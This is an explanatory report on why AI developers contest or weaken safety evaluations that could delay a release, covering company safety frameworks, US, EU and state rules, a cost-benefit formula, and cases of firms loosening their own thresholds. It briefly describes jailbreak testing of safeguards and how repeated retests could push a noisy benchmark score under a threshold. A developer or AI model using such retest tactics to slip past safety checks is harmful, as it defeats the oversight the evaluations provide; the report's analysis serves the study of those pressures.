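# Why AI developers contest or weaken safety evaluations that can delay a release, and what reduces the pressure

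## What is an evaluation regime, and when can a test result delay a release?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test their most capable AI models, called frontier models, before releasing them. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Release means making the model available outside the company. Company staff often use a model before its release, which is called internal deployment.

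Under some evaluations, a developer has to add protections, wait, or stop if a model turns out to be good enough at, say, breaking into computer networks. The level of ability that triggers this is a threshold, and the tests, thresholds, evaluators and consequences together make up an evaluation regime. A company can set one up for itself, or a government or legislature can create one. Because a delay reduces revenue and weakens market position, a developer has a reason to contest an unwelcome result by disputing the finding, the method or the evaluator's authority. It also has a reason to weaken the regime, so that the same model faces fewer tests, higher thresholds or milder consequences. Its ability to do either depends on who does the testing and how binding the thresholds are.

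### What evaluators test, and who they are

Dangerous capabilities get most of the attention. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve safety frameworks, the published policies in which developers name their thresholds and say what they will do when a model reaches them. METR, a US non-profit that tests frontier models, introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023. The dangers the twelve frameworks cover most often are help with biological weapons, automated cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Anthropic tested its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the biological danger by running uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps novices. It also tested how far the model could automate acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public set of biology questions.

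Evaluations of behaviour test what a model does when it has tools, a goal and some freedom. Sayash Kapoor, who studies such tests, gave an example in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). An AI agent books the correct flight but makes a serious mistake along the way, which a tester who checks only the booking will miss. In evaluations of safeguards, testers try to get forbidden help from the model using jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that get round its protections. They worry most about a universal jailbreak, which works across many kinds of request.

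Developers run many of these tests themselves. Outside evaluators need pre-release access, which in the United States mostly depends on the developer's consent. The Associated Press noted that the big companies can limit what independent firms see and can do without them. The US government has a small testing body in the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, by May 2026 five leading developers had agreed to give CAISI early access, and it had completed more than 40 assessments, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* adds that developers also hand over versions with reduced safeguards. Refusals would otherwise keep testers from measuring what a model can do. By November, the centre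 had a new name and no permanent head, and it had stopped publishing its research. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of that of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, which also tests models before release on a voluntary basis.

### From a test result to a delay

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is an example of a safety framework with written thresholds. In the version that METR quotes, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance", compared with the tools available in 2021, to novices who want to make a known biological or chemical threat. A model at that level needs safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" level, which could for instance help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, needs safeguards even during development, regardless of any release plans.

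In a hypothetical test, eighty people with basic biology training attempt a planning task, forty with the model and forty with a search engine. Sixteen succeed with the model and ten with the search engine.

These figures depend partly on the testers' judgement. The testers chose the task and how hard to work at elicitation, the evaluators' term for getting the best performance out of a model. A poor score can come from a weak model or from careless prompting. Only seven of the twelve frameworks contain a commitment to elicit a model's full capability.

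The next step is to interpret the result, which is difficult here. The model's group did better by 15 percentage points, but with groups this small the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about minus 5 to plus 35. The data are therefore consistent both with a model that makes no difference and with one that more than doubles a novice's chances. OpenAI also hasn't said how large an improvement counts as "meaningful". The control group is another problem, because a search engine of 2026 may itself contain AI, so the trial could understate the model's help relative to a 2021 baseline. Someone has to decide whether to risk delaying a model that was safe enough or releasing one that was not. A result can also fall just short of the threshold. OpenAI once described its deep research model, tested before safeguards were added, as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices.

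A few developers, including xAI and Magic, rely more on numerical benchmark scores. A numerical score leaves less to dispute when the result arrives, though disputes then shift to whether the benchmark measures the danger at all. Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds because it says they allow flexibility while understanding of these risks is still at an early stage.

At OpenAI, under the same version of the framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group then weighs the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. If the model is judged to have reached "High", the developer adds safeguards: filters that block dangerous requests, limits on who may use certain functions, and tighter security around the model's weights (the file of numbers that makes up the model, which a thief would want). A second round of testing then covers the safeguards.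 Deciding how many days of failed jailbreak attempts are enough again takes judgement.

Crossing a threshold normally makes a release conditional on safeguards rather than forbidding it. The delay is the time the developer needs to build and test those safeguards, so a company that built them in advance can cross a threshold without losing any time. A halt becomes possible only when the safeguards fall short.

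### How binding the regimes are

The table sets out the answers for December 2026. The two state laws appear separately because their fines and starting dates differ.

| Regime | Can a bad result legally stop a release? | Who decides? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's safety framework | Not by itself | The developer | None by itself |
| US voluntary framework of 2026 | No | The developer; the NSA Director decides only whether a model falls under it | None |
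| EU AI Act | Yes, though no prior approval is necessary | The European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | No, but breaking one's own published framework is unlawful | The developer; the state Attorney General can sue | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | No | The developer; the state Attorney General can sue | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations |

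**Company frameworks.** The twelve frameworks differ in how firmly they bind the companies. Meta promised to stop development if a model reaches its critical threshold and the company cannot mitigate the risk. Amazon promised "appropriate safeguards", and xAI listed thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". By METR's count, nine of the twelve include conditions for halting a release and eight include conditions for halting development. All twelve include provisions for updating the policy. The company whose release would be delayed sets the threshold, interprets the result and can revise the framework. Anthropic has revised its framework since METR quoted it.

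**The voluntary US framework.** President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and a voluntary framework for developers. The benchmarking process includes a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, decides which models are covered after consulting other officials. Under the voluntary framework, a developer can find out whether its model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help select "trusted partners" to receive it early, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure. Because the 30 days come before the release to those partners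 rather than the public launch, ordinary customers may wait longer than a month. The order's benchmarking covers only cyber capabilities, not biological weapons.

Section 3(c) of the order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* concludes that the government cannot veto a launch and that developers keep control of the timing. Companies face no penalty for staying out of the framework. But *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) warns clients that a company outside it may be at a disadvantage for government contracts or for selection as a trusted partner. A source in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said companies cooperate because they want to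 be in the government's "good graces". How long a bad result delays a release therefore depends on how much the company values the government's goodwill.

The framework was due by 1 August. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quoted a White House official as saying that it was complete by the deadline and that the administration did not have to "broadcast" a document just because it was unclassified. Fortune (2026) reported that companies agreed to the arrangement at a White House meeting on 4 August but could not take the text home. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 September that they were not allowed to scan or photograph it either, and have since relied more or less on memory.

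The public knows the framework's contents only from people who were briefed on it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, they said that the framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without a clear definition of either, and that it excludes open models, which anyone can download. Employees would have limited access to the model during the review. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, so a bad result would presumably arrive when launch plans are far advanced.

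The White House has still not published the text, as far as reporting up to early December 2026 shows. Protect Democracy, a US advocacy group, sued for it, and Allen (2026) describes the lawsuit in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. On 30 October the government replied that it was withholding all 30 records it had found. They include a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated 31 July, according to *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) by Bot Mutiny, a minor outlet that worked from the government's letter. One of the grounds for withholding was the exemption for classified information, which seems inconsistent with the official's remark in August.

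The government and developers can also keep the findings and the names of participants secret, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that his company submitted its model GPT-6 Astra. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether any review has delayed a release. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also objects that the NSA Director both sets the standard and judges which models meet it, with no outside check for errors.

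The administration's other arrangement with developers, an accord that six technology companies signed on 29 September, is also voluntary. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) describes a single page of promises about internal controls, audits and outside evaluation. *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (CNA, 2026) reports that at a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The government has stronger powers under other laws. In June the Commerce Department reportedly placed export controls on two Anthropic models for 18 days (Harris and Cho, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, 2026).

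**Law.** The EU's AI Act is the only one of the statutes that lets an authority take a model off the market. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Many providers show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Its signatories define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, and go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable.

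Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office. Under Articles 92 and 93 it can test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and it can then require the provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it. Under Article 101 it can fine providers, including those that refuse access for testing. But providers don't need the Commission's approval before a launch, so a bad result that reaches the Commission is more likely to affect a model already on sale than to delay a launch.

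California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes companies' own safety promises enforceable. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. It must also publish a report with each new frontier model, including a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, and notify the state of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The state government cannot forbid a release because of a bad test result, but a company breaks the law if it has promised to hold back a model with such a result and releases it anyway. The law's weak point is that the company may change the promise, provided that it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days.

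The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited releasing a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version lacks that prohibition and largely follows California's law, but it sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

Congress and the courts will decide whether the state laws last. Federal attempts to override them have so far come from an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute (Broadband Breakfast, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). The leading bill in the House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting duties on developers. Its Democratic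 sponsor, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), but her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes by the start of December.

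## What does a delay cost, and when does contesting an evaluation pay?

When an evaluation result stands in the way of a release, the developer has four options. It can fix the model, usually by adding safeguards. It can wait, perhaps only until a government review ends or its security team finishes its work. It can contest the result, for instance by asking for a retest or going to court. Or it can weaken the rules, by rewriting its own safety framework or persuading a legislature to change the law.

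Companies can combine these four options, with one team building filters while another argues with the evaluator. Contesting the evaluation is the easiest of the four to express as a formula.

### The condition

If the alternative is to wait, contesting pays on average when

**p × m × s × R × T > c + L**

R is the developer's weekly revenue, T is the length of the delay in weeks, s is the share of revenue that depends on the new model, and m is the profit margin on that share. The product of these four is the profit the developer loses by waiting. The chance that a contest removes the delay is p. On the right, c is the direct cost of the contest (lawyers, outside experts, staff time), and L is the loss of trust among regulators, customers and staff, expressed in money.

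A hypothetical developer has revenue of $65 billion a year, or $1.25 billion a week. If a fifth of this revenue depends on the new model (s = 20%), half of that fifth is profit (m = 50%), and the delay lasts six weeks, then waiting costs 0.5 × 0.2 × $1.25 billion × 6 = $750 million.

If contesting the evaluation costs $20 million and does not reduce trust in the company, it pays when p exceeds 20/750, or 2.7 per cent. A developer looking only at the money would therefore contest results that it believed were almost certainly right. If the company also loses $100 million through reduced trust, the break-even chance rises to 16 per cent. Doubling the cost of contesting to $40 million then raises it only to about 19 per cent. Most of the restraint therefore has to come from the loss of trust, L, which is also the hardest of these numbers to measure.

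T is the time that a successful contest saves compared with the developer's best alternative, so it may be shorter than the delay the evaluator has in mind. If engineers can fix the model in two weeks, winning saves at most two weeks, worth $250 million, and the break-even chance (with L at $100 million) rises to 48 per cent. Contests also take time. If a decision comes after three of the six weeks, the gain halves and the break-even chance is 32 per cent. Quick fixes and slow appeals both discourage contests, though a slow appeal also hurts a developer with a good case.

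Weakening the regime usually costs more than disputing one result, but the gain recurs. Suppose a rule would delay three models a year by six weeks each. Removing it would save $2.25 billion a year, so a $200 million campaign that also costs $100 million in lost trust pays for itself within a year if its chance of success is above 13 per cent. A developer may therefore accept a single result and still fight the rule behind it. Rewriting the developer's own framework costs even less. The company needs nobody's consent, so the chance of success is close to 100 per cent and lost trust is almost the only cost.

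### What Anthropic's accounts add

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026, and its prospectus gives real values for some of these variables. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $16,956 million, from the amended filing of 2 November. That makes R about $1.29 billion a week, close to the figure in the example. This is an average for the quarter, and revenue was 47 per cent higher than in the previous quarter, so weekly revenue was probably higher by late September. Growth had nonetheless slowed, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

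The margin, m, is harder to estimate. It should count only the costs that fall when sales fall. According to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*, Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure, which leaves 43 per cent of revenue. Its adjusted operating margin, which leaves out items such as share-based pay, was 15 per cent in the third quarter. Neither figure matches m exactly, and 15 per cent is too low because it subtracts salaries, which don't fall with sales.

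Much of the compute bill doesn't fall either. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic must pay for most of its cloud contracts "regardless of actual usage", which suggests that even 43 per cent could be too low. But Anthropic manages its chips as a single pool and can move idle ones to other work, which reduces the loss. The calculations below use 43 per cent as a working figure.

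The published accounts of the prospectus give no number for s, but they do describe how customers pay. Most revenue depends on usage, and the five largest customers bring in about a quarter of it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* adds, from a draft, that many large clients have no long-term contract. Customers who pay by use can move to a better model quickly, which suggests a high s. But they can keep using the old model while they wait, in which case the company loses only the extra business the new one would have brought.

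Rijo also gives a net revenue retention of about 900 per cent, meaning existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. Spending can change quickly, but the figure doesn't separate growth due to new models from growth due to new uses for old ones.

A post by thezvi attributes part of the third-quarter slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models were weaker relative to OpenAI's, which is the nearest thing to evidence on how much revenue depends on new models. This is a commentator's interpretation, and the post also mentions customers' problems with data retention and a possible seasonal dip. thezvi also interprets the prospectus as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI. If so, nearly all of the company's revenue depends on new models in the long run, although the share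 at stake in any six weeks is much smaller.

The table shows how much depends on these choices. Each row is for a six-week delay and a contest costing $20 million.

| Assumptions | Profit lost by waiting | Break-even p if L = 0 | Break-even p if L = $100m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical developer: R = $1.25bn, s = 20%, m = 50% | $750m | 2.7% | 16% |
| Anthropic's R ($1.29bn), s = 20%, m = 50% | $774m | 2.6% | 16% |
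| Same R, s = 20%, m = 43% | $666m | 3.0% | 18% |
| Same R, s = 20%, m = 15% | $232m | 8.6% | 52% |
| Same R, s = 5%, m = 43% | $166m | 12% | 72% |
| Same R, s = 50%, m = 43% | $1,664m | 1.2% | 7% |

If contesting an evaluation would cost the company $100 million in lost trust, it needs a very good case when s is 5 per cent but hardly needs one when s is 50 per cent. Anthropic presumably knows roughly where its own s falls between those values, but outsiders don't know.

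Anthropic could easily afford to wait. It held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, about 200 times the $666 million in the third row. The pressure comes more from its spending commitments. CNN Chile puts the compute and other purchases due in the following twelve months at $69.8 billion. That is $1.34 billion a week, slightly more than the company's average weekly revenue in the third quarter, so revenue has to keep growing just to cover those purchases.

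### What rivals add

When a developer has close rivals, its losses from a delay may continue after the delay ends. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a six-week delay "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Positions changed quickly in the autumn of 2026. In thezvi's judgement, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive while Anthropic struggled, then Anthropic's Opus 5.5 became clearly the best model available, though it might keep that position only until OpenAI's next releases.

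A delay in such a market takes away the weeks in which a model earns most. If a new model would lead for ten weeks and attract extra business only while it leads, a six-week delay permanently loses the developer 60 per cent of that business. Some existing customers may also leave and not come back. If customers who bring in 1 per cent of Anthropic's revenue moved to a rival for a year, the company would lose a further $288 million at a 43 per cent margin. The break-even chance in the third row would then fall from 18 to 13 per cent. Much of this extra loss disappears if the same rule delays every competitor, so a developer has more reason to contest a result that delays only its own model.

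Competition might also change how people decide, apart from its effect on costs and benefits. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants play a simple race. In each round, a player chose Safe development and moved one step, or Unsafe development and moved one and a half steps for a higher immediate payoff. Every Unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback, which applied if the player won or tied. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round.

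Neither of the two preregistered hypotheses was supported. Players facing a maximum risk of 90 per cent chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60 per cent, and a player's general risk appetite did not predict the choices. The effect in the paper's title comes from a later, exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered that player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result only just reaches statistical significance in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and misses it in another (p = 0.113). For a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated effect is slightly in the opposite direction.

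The opponent's last move was a much better predictor. At the baseline of the fullest models, the odds of an Unsafe choice were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high after the opponent chose Unsafe. The researchers then simulated a population of players with different strategies. Always choosing Unsafe did best in their reference case when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, but at 90 per cent, starting with Safe and then responding to the opponent did best.

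This is weak evidence about AI companies, because the participants weren't running one and no evaluator could stop them. Still, it suggests that a developer may give more weight to what a rival has just done than to its own place in the race. If one company weakened its safety framework without visible harm to itself, others might follow even if their own costs and benefits had not changed.

### Why noisy tests invite contests

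The chance of winning a contest depends partly on how often tests hold back models that are safe enough. Suppose one model in ten is really above a threshold, and a test flags 90 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the rest. Out of 100 models it flags 18, nine correctly and nine by mistake. Even a perfect reviewer would overturn half of these results, so p would be 50 per cent for a developer that knew nothing more about its model. That is far above every break-even figure in the table except the two highest. The test also misses one dangerous model, and that error is not corrected because the developer has no reason to contest the result.

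Random error raises p even for a developer whose model really is over the threshold. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, describe a benchmark score with the equation

s = q + ξ + ε/B

where s is now the score, q the model's true quality, ξ a systematic bias, ε random error and B the validity of the benchmark. If B halves, the typical random error doubles. The authors argue that this happens as models improve. A benchmark separates models well only if its questions are about as hard as the best models can manage, and questions lose their value when models find them easy, when they leak into training data, or when developers train for them.

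Suppose the threshold is a score of 50 and the model's true level stays at 55, so the model is no safer at a retest than it was before. If the random error has a standard deviation of 5 points, a single retest comes out below 50 about 16 per cent of the time. With a standard deviation of 10 points, it does so 31 per cent of the time. Anthropic's break-even chance in the third row was 18 per cent, so a single retest would be worthwhile only if the standard deviation is 10 points. A developer that can take three retests and submit the lowest score raises its chances to 40 per cent with the smaller error and 67 per cent with the larger one.

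Better tests would reduce the problem, but Esposito and Zhang show that a private producer of benchmarks will invest too little if it receives only part of a valid benchmark's value to society. Questions hard enough to separate the best models also need scarce experts, and in Esposito and Zhang's model these questions become more expensive as AI improves.

The paper also discusses incentives to capture benchmarks, or gain influence over them, though its four formal propositions concern benchmark decay, cost and underinvestment. The cost condition more directly implies that the incentive grows with the stakes. A year earlier, Anthropic's quarterly revenue was $1,382 million. With the same margin and share of revenue at stake, a six-week delay would have cost it about $54 million, so a contest costing $120 million in money and trust would have cost more than it saved even if success was certain.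 After revenue grew twelvefold, the same contest needed only an 18 per cent chance of success to break even. The loss of trust probably also grows with a company, but not necessarily as fast.

### Liability, trust and conviction

A developer that overturns a correct result and then releases a dangerous model may have to pay for the harm. Subtracting this expected liability, D, from the value of winning changes the condition to p × (m × s × R × T − D) > c + L. If releasing the model carries a 2 per cent chance of a $10 billion damages bill, D is $200 million, and the chance of success Anthropic needs to break even rises from 18 to 26 per cent. If D exceeds $666 million, contesting loses money even when it is certain to succeed.

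Fines are mostly too small to have this effect. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter. The EU's maximum fine of 3 per cent of worldwide turnover is a more serious threat, but it is based on turnover in the preceding financial year. The maximum for Anthropic in 2026 would therefore be about $138 million, based on its 2025 revenue of $4.59 billion. If it were based on revenue in the twelve months to September 2026, it would be roughly $1 billion.

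Liability may also fall on an AI provider's customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells access to several competing firms, which bear the cost when the AI causes an accident. The firms will pay more for a safer AI, so the provider has some reason to invest in safety, but it may invest too little because it receives only part of the benefit. In this analysis, a legal minimum raises safety investment, but a strict one cuts profits and might drive the provider out of the market. The paper covers everyday failures such as toxic output or unqualified advice and sets catastrophic risks aside, so the result doesn't apply directly to thresholds for biological weapons or cyberattacks.

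AI executives also suggest that customers pay for safety. Amodei has argued that businesses want models they can control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). Nolan (2026) wrote in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* that Anthropic's decision to withhold its model Claude Mythos from the public in April 2026 could "pay off in the long run". If they are right, visible restraint has a benefit that belongs on the right-hand side of the condition, next to L. Amodei has an obvious interest in saying so, and neither he nor Nolan estimates the size of the benefit.

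On 30 November Anthropic announced that it was putting off the training of its next model by at least six weeks, and its shares closed 15.9 per cent higher that day. The rise doesn't show how investors respond when a test result holds up a release, because Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated over the weekend, and investors may have been buying because of those.

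Still, the effect on the share price could easily outweigh everything else in the calculation. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* put Anthropic's value at around $1.3 trillion. One per cent of that is $13 billion, about twenty times the profit lost in six weeks. Investors can also change their minds quickly. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that, shortly before the listing, some cut their valuation from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week of seeing financial details. A delay that made investors doubt the company's growth would cost its owners far more than the lost sales, and so would a scandal over a result the company had fought and suppressed.

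Listing also makes it harder to change a threshold quietly. Rijo reports that Anthropic told investors in its amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its framework's definition of AI dramatically accelerating progress. If the company now redefined that threshold, shareholders could compare the two versions.

Conviction also affects how a developer responds to a possible delay. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over safety and not to "bend to either business or political pressure", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Anthropic's founders can keep such a promise because a special share gives them 50.1 per cent of the votes on normal matters. It is less clear whether they would keep it if doing so were very expensive. thezvi found that the prospectus played down the company's willingness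 to bear real costs for safety, although Amodei described the November measures as "costly delays". Conviction can also lead to more contests, because a developer that sincerely believes a test is wrong may fight the result even when it expects to lose money by doing so.

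## What have developers done when their own thresholds stood in the way?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each loosened parts of their own safety frameworks between October 2024 and February 2026. But in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also held back models and postponed training, in one case for about four months.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised matching safeguards for any model that reached a given capability, and a pause if it could not provide them. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, explained in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (2025) that such a rule also affects how a company spends its money. Leaders easily come to see the teams that improve models as essential and safety work as a pleasant extra. If missing safeguards can halt development, leaders have a reason to hire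 people to build those safeguards early.

Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards include a standard for protecting a model's weights from theft. In mid-May 2025, Anthropic narrowed that standard so that it no longer covered insiders who already had access to the systems that process the weights. About a week later, it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3, with the narrower standard in place. Anthropic considered such insiders beyond the scope of ASL-3, but it didn't explain why it changed the rule just before a release.

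Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 as a precaution while it was still working out whether the model had passed the threshold, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025). The company accepted a requirement it might have disputed, but it also made that requirement easier to meet in the same month.

Critics of the May change objected mainly to its timing. Outsiders need time to read a policy before they can press for a better one, and a company that changes a rule in the week before its first use gives them almost none. The people making a late change also know which model it will help. But companies wrote these policies before anyone understood the risks well. They learn more as a model approaches a threshold, and an unbiased company might then conclude that its original requirement was too strict.

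Outsiders can't tell from a company's behaviour whether the judgement behind it was fair or biased, so it seems reasonable to count a substantial late weakening of its policy against the company unless it publishes convincing reasons. A fixed period for public comment would also help, though changes that make a policy stricter could be exempt.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the central promise to pause development when the company lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that the company couldn't make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead", as quoted in Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own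 safety commitments*. Gallagher covers the findings of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to these policies.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason. He said the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under that pressure. Outside critics Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. They argued that the investors and computing providers who pay for training runs would not tolerate commitments that reduced their returns.

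The prediction was right about Anthropic's promise but less accurate about its conduct. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, the same month it began voluntarily withholding its strongest model, Claude Mythos. Amodei later wrote that the company had held the model back from February to June, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post that is otherwise very critical of him.

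Karnofsky's remark also works as a defence of version 3.0. If a result can stop a company's development, the staff who interpret it will look for reasons why it doesn't count. They can report more freely when nothing follows automatically, though a frank report protects people only if someone acts on it. Anthropic did announce in the autumn of 2026 that it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Under the old policy, that announcement might have forced it to choose between pausing and showing that its safeguards were adequate. But METR had spent more than two months inside the company studying this question, which would have made a denial hard to sustain.

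California's SB 53 still leaves developers room to make such revisions. Just before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with it. Gallagher describes this framework as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. The law therefore makes only the framework's vague promises enforceable, and the detailed ones in the Responsible Scaling Policy remain voluntary.

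### Clauses about competitors

Developers often measure marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to some baseline, such as a world in which people have only search engines. Some use a competitor's model as the baseline, so their own model counts as less of a problem if the competitor has already released something equally dangerous.

Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. METR had proposed a similar escape clause. Painter said that a company using it should alert the authorities, call for state intervention, and tell its staff and the public that the danger was now real. He added that companies' exact duties in this situation still needed to be worked out.

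The later clauses apply in much more ordinary circumstances. The table lists those that companies added to existing frameworks, with wording and reasons from Williams and colleagues.

| Company and date | What the clause allowed | Next release | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Lowering safeguards if another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a week later | The added risk would be "small" |
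| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Adopting its own protocols depending on whether others adopt similar ones | Gemini 2.0 Pro (experimental), within days | No detailed reason |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Adjusting requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | o3 and o4-mini, a day later | The rival's model would limit how far OpenAI could reduce the risk |

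The close dates don't show that the companies needed these clauses to release these models. By OpenAI's assessment, neither o3 nor o4-mini reached its "High" level. OpenAI attached the most conditions to its clause. It would adjust its requirements only if this did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, would acknowledge the change publicly, and would keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic promised to push for US regulation if it used its clause.

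Google DeepMind deleted its sentence in September 2025, though it can still lower security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon included comparisons with other models or tools in their first frameworks in February 2025, so they had no earlier wording to weaken. Meta's critical threshold applies only if a catastrophe could not happen without "this particular model". Taken literally, this condition would exclude two equally dangerous models from different companies, because either could enable the catastrophe without the other.

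Williams and colleagues, writing for the research group GovAI, doubt that a company can apply these clauses reliably. The company has to judge what a rival's model can do, often from the rival's own publicity, when Anthropic found it hard to tell whether even its own Opus 4 had crossed a threshold. It also has to judge safeguards that the rival may keep secret. Overestimating the model or underestimating the safeguards leads the company to conclude that it may relax its own protections, and it gains commercially from either mistake.

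Small increases in risk can also compound. If four developers in turn each accept 10 per cent more risk than they find, the total rises by 46 per cent, although no single decision looks reckless. The AI clauses let a company move towards a less careful competitor. European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones, but they require a new system to be at least as safe as the state of the art.

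### Does a pause by one company achieve anything?

Anthropic's reason for version 3.0 and OpenAI's reason for its clause are both based on the assumption that one company's restraint achieves little if its rivals carry on. Whether this is true depends on how people would misuse the models.

Suppose a company with 50 per cent of all users is deciding whether to drop its safeguards. A rival with 25 per cent has none, and the remaining 25 per cent of users have protected models. Of the people who want to cause harm, 40 per cent will seek out the least protected model, and the others will try the assistant they already use. If the company keeps its safeguards, 55 per cent of these people reach an unprotected model. If it drops them, 85 per cent do. The company's safeguards would make no difference only if all of these people were willing to switch.

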